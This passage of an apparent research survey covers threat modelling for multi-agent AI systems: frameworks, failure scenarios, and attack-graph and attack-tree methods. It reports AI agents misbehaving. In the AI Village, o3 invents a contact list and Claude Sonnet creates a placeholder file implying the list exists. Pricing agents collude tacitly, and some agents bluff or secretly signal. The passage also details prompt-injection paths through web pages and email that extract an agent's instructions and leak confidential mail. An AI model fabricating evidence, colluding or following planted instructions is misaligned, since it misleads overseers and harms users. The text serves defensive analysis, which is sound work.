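Here *B* is a standard severity score out of 10 for the underlying attack, and *A* is the sum of ten factors specific to agents, each worth 0, ½ or 1. The 0.97 is used because the attacks are demonstrations, not known crimes. A score of 7.0 or more is High. For the reuse of an old mandate, *B* is 8.9. *A* is 4 with one shopping agent, which gives a score of 6.3, and rises to 5 with several agents that can spend the same mandate at once, which gives 6.7.

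Interaction between agents is only one of the ten factors, so it can add at most about half a point. That seems too little for an attack that several agents can multiply. A team that fixed only its High threats would not fix this one in either case.

Demonstrations on a system that the attackers built themselves can show that a threat is possible, but not how common the weakness is in other companies' systems. They are still better evidence than a list of threats. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) reports a similar test on a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. Replaying traffic and tampering with the agent's stored logs, two threats from the paper's MAESTRO analysis, delayed the agent's updates and increased its computing load. The test used a single agent, so it doesn't show how faults spread between agents.

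### What 65.3% coverage means

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 security frameworks for AI, scoring each on a three-point scale against 193 threat items in nine categories. OWASP's agent-security work came first, with 65.3% coverage.

The 193 items came mostly from a language model. The team compiled an 86-chapter description of how companies build agent systems, then had a model go through it and propose threats that single, stateless models don't face. This produced about 1,700 candidates. An expert with an industry certification in agent systems reviewed them for accuracy and relevance, and the team organised the results into the final list.

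Many of the items concern people who approve agents' actions. In one, a reviewer sees a request to "schedule follow-up emails" with a single button that triggers five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. If several agents share the work, each agent's screen shows only its own tools, so no screen shows the whole sequence. A company could learn from this item regardless of how any framework scored on it.

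The published figures make sense if each item scores 1, 2 or 3 and OWASP's 65.3% is its average score divided by 3. Its average would then be 1.96, just below the minimum of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues expected, and a framework that ignored every item would still get 33%. The percentage can't be the share of items that OWASP covers, because OWASP would then have to cover more than half of at least one category, and Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework did.

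On that reading, the averages limit how much direct guidance the frameworks can contain. OWASP averaged 1.96, so it can have the top score on at most 48% of the items, and the share could be much lower if many items scored 2. The weakest category was non-determinism, meaning agents' tendency to behave differently on the same input. It averaged 1.231 across all 16 frameworks, so at least 77% of its scores must have been the lowest possible. Data leakage was only slightly higher, at 1.340. Five of the items had no coverage in any framework.

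The comparison suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a single framework. OWASP did best on system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office did best on development and operation. But the exact ranking deserves little weight. Some items overlap, such as two that describe on-screen suggestions that run tools without showing them, so a framework can gain or lose credit twice for the same advice. A different model or reviewer might also have produced a different list.

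### Would another team find the same threats?

The best argument for checklists is that a team can use them before deployment, when changes are easy to make, and repeat the exercise later. Software can do some of the repetition. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a scanner that classifies threats by MAESTRO layer whenever a developer proposes a code change. It scanned a sample agent with 169 data flows in about three seconds and found nine threats.

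Leath and Huang, who are promoting their own tool, say the main problem is drift, which happens when a developer adds a tool or edits an agent's instructions and the old threat model no longer fits. That is plausible, and checking every change automatically is a sensible response. But the scanner reads code, so it concentrates on layers 1 to 3, while the interactions between agents are mostly in layer 7.

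Listing a threat doesn't mean that anyone will detect it. Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner to look for the threats in their catalogue, and tried it on 18 cases of them in four versions of their test system. It found 14. One of the four it missed was the failure that most clearly arises from the graph of interactions, in which several sub-agents each take a valid step but together exceed what the user wanted.

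A threat list also depends on who makes it and what method they use. To check their catalogue of 48 threats, Aviv and colleagues ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to do a STRIDE analysis, once on each of the five AP2 deployments. It produced 124 threats, which matched 32 of the 48 at least partly and added nothing new. The tool missed one of nine threats that involve false authority, but four of seven that involve missing or misleading records of who did what. Aviv and colleagues say the agreement may have been increased by starting both analyses from the same description of the protocol.

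People seem to agree better on a threat's severity once someone has described it. Eight outside raters, who didn't have to find any threats themselves, scored threats from the AP2 catalogue and matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. Agreement is easier when most threats fall in the same band. A measure that corrects for chance gave 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, with a wide margin of error (0.52 to 0.98).

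Nobody appears to have published a test in which two teams separately apply MAESTRO to the same system. The nearest evidence comes from older software. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two teams in an industrial case study, one using STRIDE and the other a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the other team 13, but 15 of the STRIDE team's lacked enough detail to assess, which left 12 correct ones against 13. The lists differed, though four high-priority threats appeared on both. With one team per method, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the method rather than the people.

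*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) used more teams, who analysed a home monitoring system during a two-hour class. The researchers measured how many of the reported threats were correct, but not how many threats each team missed, which matters more for failure paths between agents.

A company could roughly estimate how many threats it has missed by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one team finds 12 threats, the other finds 13, and six appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's threats. This suggests that its 13 are about half of the total, which would be 26. The two teams together have found 19 of those. The true total is probably higher, because teams that use the same checklist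 tend to overlook the same things.

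## Scenarios of failure across organisations and sectors

Some researchers use scenarios instead of checklists. They imagine a group of agents at work, usually with nobody attacking it, and reason step by step about how ordinary behaviour could end in harm. A careful scenario can show that a failure is possible, or that nobody is responsible for preventing it, but not how often it happens, because the scenario's author chose every step.

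Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would leave them better off. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

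Agents can fail to coordinate on a routine task even when they share a goal. In a scenario from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks the company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with a field for the departure airport would have helped, because the booking agent would have found the field empty and asked.

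A simple case of conflict is a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to a paid service. Each agent uses as many as its own task needs, so the allowance runs out early and every task stalls. GovSim, a 2024 simulation that Reid and colleagues cite, provides some evidence that agents can fail this way. In it, language models harvested a shared resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Newer models may do better.

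Hammond and colleagues also list seven *risk factors* that make such failures more likely. The most relevant to mapping how agents interact is *network effects*. An error can pass from agent to agent, a few new connections can change how the whole group behaves, and agents with similar designs can fail together.

### When one organisation runs every agent

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia (2025) examine the simplest case, in which one organisation controls how every agent is set up. They warn that even then, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". For example, when a company hires somebody, its personnel agent may need to coordinate with one agent that grants computer access and another that sets up pay, and testing each agent separately doesn't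 test the handovers between them.

They describe six failure modes:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's mistake spreads to others.
- Communication failures: agents misread each other, lose information or get stuck in a loop of messages.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.
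- Deficient theory of mind: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or is trying to do.
- Mixed motives: each agent pursues a sensible objective, but the group does badly.

These are of different kinds, and the team later reorganised them. In their 2026 report, monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives are risk factors, and poor theory of mind is a mechanism behind communication failures. This grouping is better because a company can run ten agents on one model for a year without an accident. A shared model therefore belongs on the map as a property of the agents, while a failure path has to show the events that follow.

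The 2025 report covers how to identify failures and estimate their likelihood, but not their severity or what to do about them. It recommends moving from simulations to real use in stages, with more exposure to possible harm at each stage. It also excludes adversarial settings and concentrates on agents that are unreliable rather than deceptive, on the grounds that incompetence caused most organisations' problems at the time. The later report discusses deception more, including agents that bluff in negotiations or secretly signal to each other.

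### Three tiers of governance

In 2026, Reid and colleagues extended the analysis to agents that meet agents from other organisations, in a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They sort systems into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Common rules | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation sets the rules for every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | The five agents in the refund service |
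| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform sets | The shared framework stands behind its members | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace |
| Open environment | No rules bind everyone, though some participants may adopt voluntary standards | Each agent verifies what it can and otherwise distrusts strangers | A personal agent that deals with unfamiliar services on the web |

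The tiers matter because a company has less power to fix failures further down the table. For each failure, Reid and colleagues list possible controls and who could apply them. They call their list of failures "selective rather than exhaustive". They also say data on real failures remains scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations, so nobody can yet use incident records to check which scenarios are common.

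Placing a system in a tier is harder than it looks in the table. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but they also warn that a customer may send an agent to a service built for people. If a customer's personal agent requests a refund from the shop's refund service, the system contains an agent that the shop doesn't govern, even though the shop has changed nothing. A cautious shop would therefore plan for the lower tier from the start.

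### The contact list in the AI Village

Reid and colleagues' best example from the first tier is a real event. The AI Village is a public experiment, which the non-profit Sage runs, where models from several companies have their own computers, email and memory, and share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event there:

1. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts.
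2. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Claude Sonnet didn't point out that there was no list, and instead created an empty file whose name suggested that it contained one.
3. Other agents came across the file and took it as proof that the list existed.
4. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox.

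Reid and colleagues call this *shared-understanding drift*, in which agents adapt to each other until what they all accept no longer matches the facts. Once the file existed, the false belief could spread without any message. A graph with edges only for messages would miss the most important part of the path, which ran from Claude Sonnet to the file store and from there to everyone else.

The organisation that runs such a system can intervene at every step. It could record who created each file and on what evidence, which would distinguish an agent's empty placeholder from a real export. It could also alert a person when a file appears without a source. The Village already used models from different makers, and that was not enough. Sage eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, but by then each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search.

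### Sellers that learn not to undercut

In a hypothetical example from the federated tier, several businesses sell the same goods in an online marketplace that forbids price-fixing, and each has an agent that sets prices to maximise profit. Each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts, so a cut gains little, and that rivals often follow its price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level even though the agents exchange no messages, an outcome known as *tacit collusion*.

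Software that watches prices constantly can discourage price cuts even if nobody designed it to collude. Suppose two sellers pay $6 for an item, charge $10 and split 100 buyers a day, so each earns $200 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it attracts all 100 buyers and earns $300 a day until the other matches it, after which each earns $150. If matching takes a day, the seller that cut its price gains $100 on the first day and loses $50 on every later day, so it is worse off overall from the fourth day onwards. If matching takes a minute, the seller gains almost nothing before its earnings fall to $150 a day.

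Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations with a similar result. Margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but researchers have since produced collusion among language-model agents in simulations. Evidence therefore supports the main steps of the scenario, although it is unknown how often such agents collude in real marketplaces.

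The sellers have little incentive to fix the problem, because they profit from it and their customers bear the cost. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest measures for the marketplace, which could require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning, and could itself watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. False alarms seem likely, since prices also move together when a common supplier raises its charges. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also have little incentive to investigate.

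### Reputations that feed on themselves

In an open environment, an agent might check a shared reputation registry before doing business with an unfamiliar agent. Reid and colleagues describe how this could go wrong even without fraud, through what they call *reputation capture*. Agents with a good reputation attract more business, which earns them more ratings and so still more business, whatever the quality of their work.

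Luck could decide who benefits. Suppose two agents do equally good work, but one starts with two good ratings and the other with one. Each new customer picks an agent with a probability equal to its share of the ratings, then gives it another good rating. In the long run, the agent with the early lead has a 19% chance of holding more than 90% of the ratings. The imbalance would be greater if customers always chose the agent with the most ratings.

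Nobody is clearly responsible for correcting this. A registry's operator could cap or reset scores, but no authority can make everyone use that registry. A company can limit how much its agents risk in dealing with an unfamiliar agent, which protects the company but doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

The evidence is also thinner here. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which more capable agents got better deals from other agents. Other researchers have extrapolated from such results to a loop in which successful agents earn money, buy more computing power and become even more capable. Reid and colleagues say that agents capturing or building their own infrastructure has "not yet been observed at scale". They say they are exploring what could happen rather than forecasting it.

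### Agentology: drawing links that are not messages

Agents can affect each other through the file, the prices and the ratings they share. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) introduced *Agentology*, a graphical language with a symbol for such links. The three researchers, at Fraunhofer FOKUS in Berlin, study failures that could harm a large part of society. They consider Hammond and colleagues' report the closest to their work, but put more weight on effects outside the system of agents.

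Agentology has two kinds of diagram. A *structure diagram* shows who interacts with whom, and a *process diagram* shows what happens in which order:

| Diagram | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Three agent shapes | Predictable software, unpredictable software (such as a language model), or a person or group |
| Structure | Information line | One agent informs another or delegates a task to it |
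| Structure | Communication line | Two agents communicate, or one assigns the other a task and expects a reaction |
| Structure | Coordination line | Agents affect each other by changing their surroundings or through a technical system |
| Structure | Repeated-path line | Shorthand for information or a task that passes through one or more similar agents |
| Structure | Trigger, effect, subsystem and description | What starts the system, what it causes, which parts belong together, and any notes |
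| Process | Rounded box | One stage of the process |
| Process | Solid arrow | One stage comes before another |
| Process | Dashed arrow | A later stage feeds back into an earlier one and either reinforces or inhibits it |
| Process | Upward arrow | Several stages together produce something on a larger scale |

A line between two agents in a structure diagram resembles an edge in an interaction graph, but a solid arrow in a process diagram means only that one stage precedes another. The dashed arrows are the most useful addition because several of these scenarios are loops rather than one-way paths from a fault to a harm, and the harm grows with each cycle.

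### Herding in an electricity market

Darius and colleagues apply the language to a *smart grid*, an electricity network that uses software to balance supply and demand. In their version, homes with solar panels and batteries buy and sell power. A *virtual power plant* pools many of these homes and trades on their behalf. AI agents do much of the trading across the network.

A structure diagram of their herding scenario could have a weather forecast as the trigger, trading bots as unpredictable software, and traders and journalists as people. Coordination lines would connect the bots, because they react to each other's effect on the price. The process diagram has four stages on its lower level, which together produce herding on the level above:

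1. A favourable forecast for renewable energy creates optimism in the news.
2. Bots that analyse the tone of the news treat it as a signal to buy, and the price rises slightly.
3. Other bots and human traders, who follow price trends, see the rise and buy too.
4. Trade media report the rising price, which creates more optimism and sends the process back to the start.

The feedback from the fourth stage to the first keeps the bubble growing. The third stage also contains a shorter loop, in which trend-followers push up the price they are following. The price stops reflecting the cost of generating power, and eventually an unexpected event or a wave of selling causes a crash. This can happen even if every bot does what its owner intended.

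The opening step is odd, because a forecast of plentiful renewable power should normally make electricity cheaper. A bot that reads only the tone of the news might buy anyway, but a bot with a reasonable model of supply would not. The scenario works better with a trigger that suggests higher prices, such as a report of a power station breakdown.

The loop does serious damage only if it is strong enough. Suppose the first purchases raise the price by €1. If each pass around the loop adds half as much as the one before, the total rise approaches €2. If each adds 90% as much, it approaches €10, and if each adds 110% as much, the price keeps rising until something breaks the loop. The process diagram would look the same in all three cases. Darius and colleagues acknowledge this general problem, saying that Agentology has "a syntax but not semantics", meaning it has rules for drawing a system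 but no formal rules for working out what the drawing implies.

Darius and colleagues offer evidence for parts of the scenario. One study found that participants in energy markets followed each other more during extreme swings in the oil price and during crises such as COVID-19. Automated trading also has a record of sudden crashes, including the 2010 "flash crash" in American shares. None of this evidence involved the agents in the scenario. Darius and colleagues claim that even a short period of imitation could do damage, though they don't expect mature trading agents to follow prices blindly forever.

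The herding scenario they describe leads to a bubble and then a crash. They also warn of a threat to the electricity supply, but the scenario doesn't explain how a price crash would cause power cuts. That step needs its own analysis.

They leave prevention to future work, but Reid and colleagues suggest two controls for a similar loop, in which shoppers' agents rush to the cheapest provider, drive up its price, then rush to the next. A market operator could delay each trade after an agent decides to make it, or pause trading when too many agents act alike. Agents that sell when prices look too high would also weaken the loop, but Darius and colleagues think that a mix of trend-followers, contrarians and manipulators could make the market chaotic.

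### A social score that nobody designed

Darius and colleagues' other scenario is about welfare. Government agents check claims for benefits and look for fraud, while citizens have agents that apply on their behalf. A score that affects people's access to public services gradually emerges, although no one set out to build it:

1. A government agent labels an applicant "high risk". It isn't allowed to use ethnicity, but it uses postcode and household size, which can serve as proxies for it.
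2. Other agencies receive the label without the data or reasoning behind it, and treat it as a fact about the person.
3. Their agents use similar data and methods, so they tend to agree. Each agency takes the others' agreement as confirmation.
4. The government directs more checks at people with the label and gives others easier access.
5. Some people stop applying for help. The system may interpret this as a fall in need, which justifies a smaller budget.
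6. People lose trust in the government, and some of their agents may stop dealing with it altogether.

The mistake at the third step resembles the one in the refund service, where the supervisor counted one wrong date as two pieces of evidence. The fourth step then produces data that seem to confirm the label. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claimants, and 5% of claims in each contain an error. If inspectors check 400 claims in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and five in the second. An agent that learns from the number of errors found, without allowing for the number of checks, will conclude that errors are four times as common in the first neighbourhood.

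The last step is unusual among the failures here because the harm comes from connections disappearing. Darius and colleagues call it an *exit risk* and say that Hammond and colleagues did not cover it. A map of current users would look smaller and tidier after the people the system had treated worst had left.

Responsibility is hard to assign. The first agency can say that it only produced a risk estimate, and each later agency can say that it relied on official information. If an applicant appeals against one decision, the label still stays in place at the other agencies. Darius and colleagues therefore doubt that individual appeals would be enough, and put more hope in organised public pressure. A more modest remedy would be to make one agency responsible for each label and require it to tell the others when the label changes. That would help with outright mistakes, but less with a bias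 that all the agencies share.

Much of the evidence comes from SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. The government used it only in poor neighbourhoods, could pass its risk reports to other agencies, and did not tell the people concerned. These facts support the first two steps and part of the fourth. But SyRI was not a group of agents that learned from each other, and Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that uses such a group. They call their analysis "explicitly prospective" and do not claim that the outcome is inevitable.

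## Working out attack paths by rule

In an *attack graph*, a program works out the steps of an attack, whereas in a scenario the author chooses every step. An analyst lists facts about a system and writes rules about what an attacker could do in given circumstances. The program then finds every route by which the rules lead from the facts to a harm.

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, built one of the best-known programs of this kind, for ordinary computer networks. A typical fact is that a web server runs a program with a known flaw. Each rule has a conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. Two of MulVAL's rules are roughly these:

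- An attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a flaw that outsiders can exploit, and the attacker can reach that program.
- An attacker can reach a program on a second machine if the attacker can run code on a first machine, and the network lets the first connect to that program.

The conclusion of each rule is a condition of the other, so the program can apply them in turn and follow an attacker across a network of any size. It works backwards from the harm, looking for a rule whose conclusion is the harm and then checking whether each condition is a known fact or the conclusion of another rule. The program can also list the facts and rules behind each result, as *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains, and this record is the attack graph. Unlike an attack tree, the graph can contain a route that nobody had thought of.

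MulVAL assumes that an attacker never loses what they have gained, which keeps the graph small. For 20 possible gains, the graph needs only 20 nodes, one for each gain, rather than the more than a million needed to represent every combination. Ou and colleagues could therefore analyse networks of thousands of machines in seconds, once they had collected the facts.

### A trip planner in twelve facts

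Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel extended MulVAL to multi-agent systems in *ATAG* (2025). They added facts about which agent takes the user's request, which agents pass information to each other, which contact the outside world, which model each runs on, and which safeguards are missing. They also added rules for attacks on language models.

One of their test applications is a trip planner with three agents in a chain. The first picks out the destination, dates and interests from a traveller's request. The second researches the destination on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. An attacker adds a recommendation for a website to the request. The second agent visits the site, where hidden text presents a dangerous place as a good one to visit, and the third agent includes it in the itinerary.

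ATAG derives this path with three rules:

| Step | Facts that the rule requires | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The first agent takes the user's request. It runs on GPT-4o-mini. That model has a known weakness to planted links. The agent has no input filter. | An attacker can plant an instruction in the first agent |
| Detour | The first agent passes its output to the second. The second runs on GPT-4o-mini. Attackers can get that model to contact outside sites. The agent has internet access. | The second agent can fetch the attacker's page and act on it |
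| Itinerary | The second agent passes its output to the third. The third runs on GPT-4o-mini. That model has a known weakness to false content in retrieved pages. The agent writes the final answer. | The traveller can receive a misleading itinerary |

The second and third rules also require the previous rule's conclusion. The first two conclusions are *intermediate goals*, which matter to the attacker only because they make the third possible.

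The easiest way to break the path is to add an input filter to the first agent. The first rule then no longer applies, so the other two conclusions no longer follow. Removing any of the other eleven facts would also break the path, because each rule needs all its conditions and there is only one route. But most of those facts describe things the service needs, such as a research agent with internet access.

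The facts must also match exactly. In the preprint's printed list, the research agent's name has two spellings, probably to save space. A program given this list would treat the spellings as two different agents and stop after the first step without reporting an error.

### Multiplying along a path

ATAG also scores agents and paths. An agent's score is the number of its connections times the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack on its model works. For a path, ATAG multiplies the success rates of the weaknesses along it. If a rule has its own score, ATAG multiplies by that too. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, ATAG uses the one with the highest score.

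The following success rates are invented: 0.6 for the entry, 0.5 for the detour and 0.8 for the itinerary. Every rule has a score of 1. The first and third agents have one connection each and the second has two, so the agents' scores are:

- first agent: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- second agent: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0
- third agent: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

The path's score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Gandhi and colleagues call the number of connections a heuristic for impact, but it is crude. In the refund service, the policy agent and the transaction agent have the same number of connections, so they would get the same score if the same attack worked equally well on both, even though only the transaction agent can pay out money.

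The path score of 0.24 is the chance that the whole attack succeeds only if the three steps are independent. They probably aren't, since wording that works on one agent may well work on the others on the same model. The chance could then be as high as 0.5, the success rate of the hardest step. It could also be much lower than 0.24, because the first agent rewrites the request and might drop the planted text. The three rates allow any value from 0 to 0.5.

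Independence stops mattering if each rate is measured in the right conditions. For any three steps,

P(all three succeed) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

So a tester would need to know how often the second agent visits the page after the first has relayed the planted recommendation. Tests of a model on its own don't measure this.

### One model decision at a time

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *threat snapshot*, which captures a single moment at which a model has to respond. The snapshot specifies the model's full input, where the attacker's text goes, and how to score the response from 0 to 1 by how well it serves the attacker. A language model keeps no memory between calls, and the surrounding software supplies everything it sees each time, so a tester can recreate one moment without running the rest of the system.

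A longer attack can be modelled as a chain of snapshots. In Bazinska and colleagues' example, a research agent reads the web and writes reports, and a trading agent reads the reports and places orders. The agent that reads untrusted pages can't trade, but an attacker might still influence trades through the reports. The first snapshot tests whether a malicious page can put the attacker's text into a report. The second tests whether such a report can make the trading agent buy. Because the second snapshot already contains the attacker's text, it measures roughly what the formula above requires.

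Bazinska and colleagues then take the lower of the two scores, instead of multiplying them, and call it a lower bound on the risk to the whole system, because other attacks might succeed too. If the scores are success rates, this seems wrong. Suppose the page's text gets into the report 40% of the time and, when it does, the trading agent buys 50% of the time. The attack succeeds 20% of the time, but the lower score is 40%. The lower score is an upper bound on the success rate of this chain. An attacker may have other routes, but nothing guarantees that they raise the overall risk to 40%.

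The team described the trading example but didn't run it. Their experiments tested single steps, and the evidence for those is much better than a list of known weaknesses. Players of an online game submitted 194,331 different attacks on ten invented agents, and the team tried 210 of the strongest on 34 models. Models generally resisted attacks better when they reasoned before answering, but larger models did no better overall than smaller ones. Each snapshot starts with the malicious page already in the model's input, so it can't measure how likely the agent is to find that page.

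### Routes that the rules leave out

An attack graph contains every path that its rules allow, so it can look more complete than it is. If the developer of the trip planner adds the input filter, ATAG's rules for this attack produce no path. But the second agent still reads the web, and an attacker could hide text on a page that it finds in an ordinary search. ATAG misses this route because its rules for the attack always begin with the agent that takes the user's request. One of the ten agents that Bazinska and colleagues invented is a travel assistant that faces this same danger from a malicious site in its search results.

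A developer could add the missing rule in a few lines, and Gandhi and colleagues invite such additions, but the developer would have to think of the attack path first.

The second test application has a similar gap. It answers a user's email with five agents: an orchestrator and four others that fetch messages, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency, and write and send replies. The attack has two stages:

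1. The attacker sends an email that gets the sorting agent to reveal its own instructions. The agent that writes replies sends them back to the attacker.
2. With this knowledge, the attacker sends a second email, which gets the reply-writing agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts. The agent already has permission to search and send, so the attacker needs no password.

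ATAG's graph for this attack has six conclusions, ending with the leak of confidential data. Under its rules, the attack works only if the orchestrator accepts the user's requests without a filter, but the attacker's text arrives by email, through the agent that fetches messages. Filtering the user's requests would therefore remove the whole attack from the graph, but the attack might still work unless the filter also checked the emails. The rules also make the first stage, in which the sorting agent's instructions leak, a condition of the second. Preventing that leak would therefore remove the data leak from the graph too, although an attacker who guessed well could skip the first stage.

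Missing facts have the same effect as missing rules. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard list of weaknesses in language models, so they started one with 44 records from three papers and their own attacks, covering 37 model versions. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the tools involved and, where known, the success rate. For example, one lists a 64% success rate for an attack on a small version of Llama 3. The team's own attack on the sorting agent's instructions has no success rate listed, so scoring a path that includes it would mean guessing the rate.

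There is barely more than one record per version, so most weaknesses of most models must be missing. The program derives attack paths only from the facts it has, so it would find no path through a model that nobody had tested. A developer could make the graph look safer by switching to an obscure model.

Experts have usually written the rules by hand. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that tools such as MulVAL can work out what an attacker can reach only after someone supplies the facts and rules. The paper tries to extract new rules from written reports of attacks. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) also tries to automate building MulVAL graphs, but leaves the accuracy of generated security rules to future work. Such methods could add missing rules faster than experts can, but an incorrect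 rule could add false paths to every graph that uses it.

### A filter that usually works

MulVAL's logic suits ordinary software because a server either has a certain flaw or doesn't. A language model, however, may obey a planted instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. ATAG's statement that a model has a weakness is true whether the attack works 1% or 99% of the time. The scores differ between those two cases, but the graph has the same shape.

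Safeguards raise the same problem. If the trip planner has an input filter, the rule removes its attack path completely, as if the filter never failed. But if the filter stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. A more useful rule would account for how well the filter works and how many attempts the attacker can make.

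A developer also cannot simply patch the weakness the way a network administrator would. Bazinska and colleagues call these vulnerabilities "insecure features" because a model's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language is also what makes it useful.

MulVAL's assumption that attackers never lose what they gain is also less accurate for agents. A planted instruction may disappear when a conversation ends or when an agent summarises its notes. This error is at least cautious, because the graph shows the attacker keeping a foothold that may be gone.

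Both test applications ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The attacks show how the method works, but they are poor evidence about the risk from current models, which might resist them or fail in other ways. The published version, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026), covers three applications.

### Trees with defences attached

ATAG doesn't explain how an attacker could alter someone else's travel request. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, pay more attention to this part of the path. They use *attack–defence trees*, which are attack trees with defences attached to the steps they make harder. Fixed rules determine the scores, although a person still draws the branches.

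Their example is a healthcare assistant, in which an orchestrator connects a language model to patient records and outside tools. One of the attacker's goals is to manipulate medical advice through prompt injection. The attacker must first gain some control over what reaches the model, then deliver the harmful instruction. Nagaraja and Bahsi score the ease of each step with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws:

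*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The four factors reflect how remotely the attacker can work, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something. A higher score means an easier attack. The tree uses the highest score when the attacker can choose among several steps, and the lowest when the attacker needs all of them.

The tree has five ways to gain control of the model's input:

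| Way in | Score |
|---|---|
| Malware on a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Stolen user account | 2.84 |
| Dishonest user | 2.84 |
| Interception of the connection | 2.22 |
| Stolen access key | 2.07 |

The attacker chooses the easiest option, so this stage scores 3.89. The injection and the path as a whole also score 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the harm to patients and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, which CVSS classes as High.

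The tree is most useful for comparing defences. If the hospital blocks only one way in, the attacker can take the easiest of the other four. Stronger controls on all five reduce the path's score from 3.89 to 1.62, while safeguards on the injection step alone reduce it to 2.22. Doing both still leaves it at 1.62, because the path's score is the minimum of its steps' scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it helps the hospital avoid paying twice for the same reduction. But two good barriers are usually harder to get past than one, and multiplying success rates would reflect that.

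The method also has an odd rule that rates the injection as complicated if most of the ways in are complicated or if there is a tie. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the treatment of ties conservative, but it makes the attack look harder. With two easy ways in and two complicated ones, the injection would score 2.22 instead of 3.89. But a sensible attacker would take an easy way in, and might then find the injection easy too.

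Without defences, many of the paths score about 7.5, so the scores do little to rank them. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of these attacks work over a network and need no special access, which gives them similar ratings. They took each step's rating from similar known flaws in ordinary software and did not attack a working assistant. The structure of the trees is therefore more informative than small differences in score.

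### Blocking everything downstream

An operator also needs to know what to do after an agent fails a test. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes an answer for banks, which keep inventories of the models they use. In its *agent dependency graph*, an edge runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents.

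The proposal also gives each agent a *composite risk score*:

*R*ᶜ = *R* + 15*F* + 5*B*

Here *R* is the agent's own risk, based on the harm it could do, its autonomy and its tools. *F* is the number of failed agents upstream and *B* is the number of blocked ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj tried this on a simulated bank with 17 agents and 15 edges. When an agent that executes trades fails its test, the system blocks six others and leaves ten running. One of the six formats reports, three steps downstream of the failure, and its own risk is only 4.8. With one failed agent and two blocked ones upstream, its composite score is 4.8 + 15 + 10 = 29.8.

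An agent directly downstream of the failure receives a penalty of 15, and the report formatter receives 25. The penalty therefore grows along a chain, whereas ATAG's path score shrinks. Narayanan and Nagaraj intend the penalty to show how deeply an agent is embedded in a cascade, but a reader who mistook it for the chance of harm could easily investigate the wrong agent first.

The penalties don't affect which agents stop, because any agent downstream of a failure stops, whatever its score. Earlier versions of such a rule might have blocked every high-risk agent permanently because its own score was above the limit, and this design avoids that. But it ignores whether agents check their input, so an agent that compares everything it receives with an independent source stops along with one that copies its input blindly.

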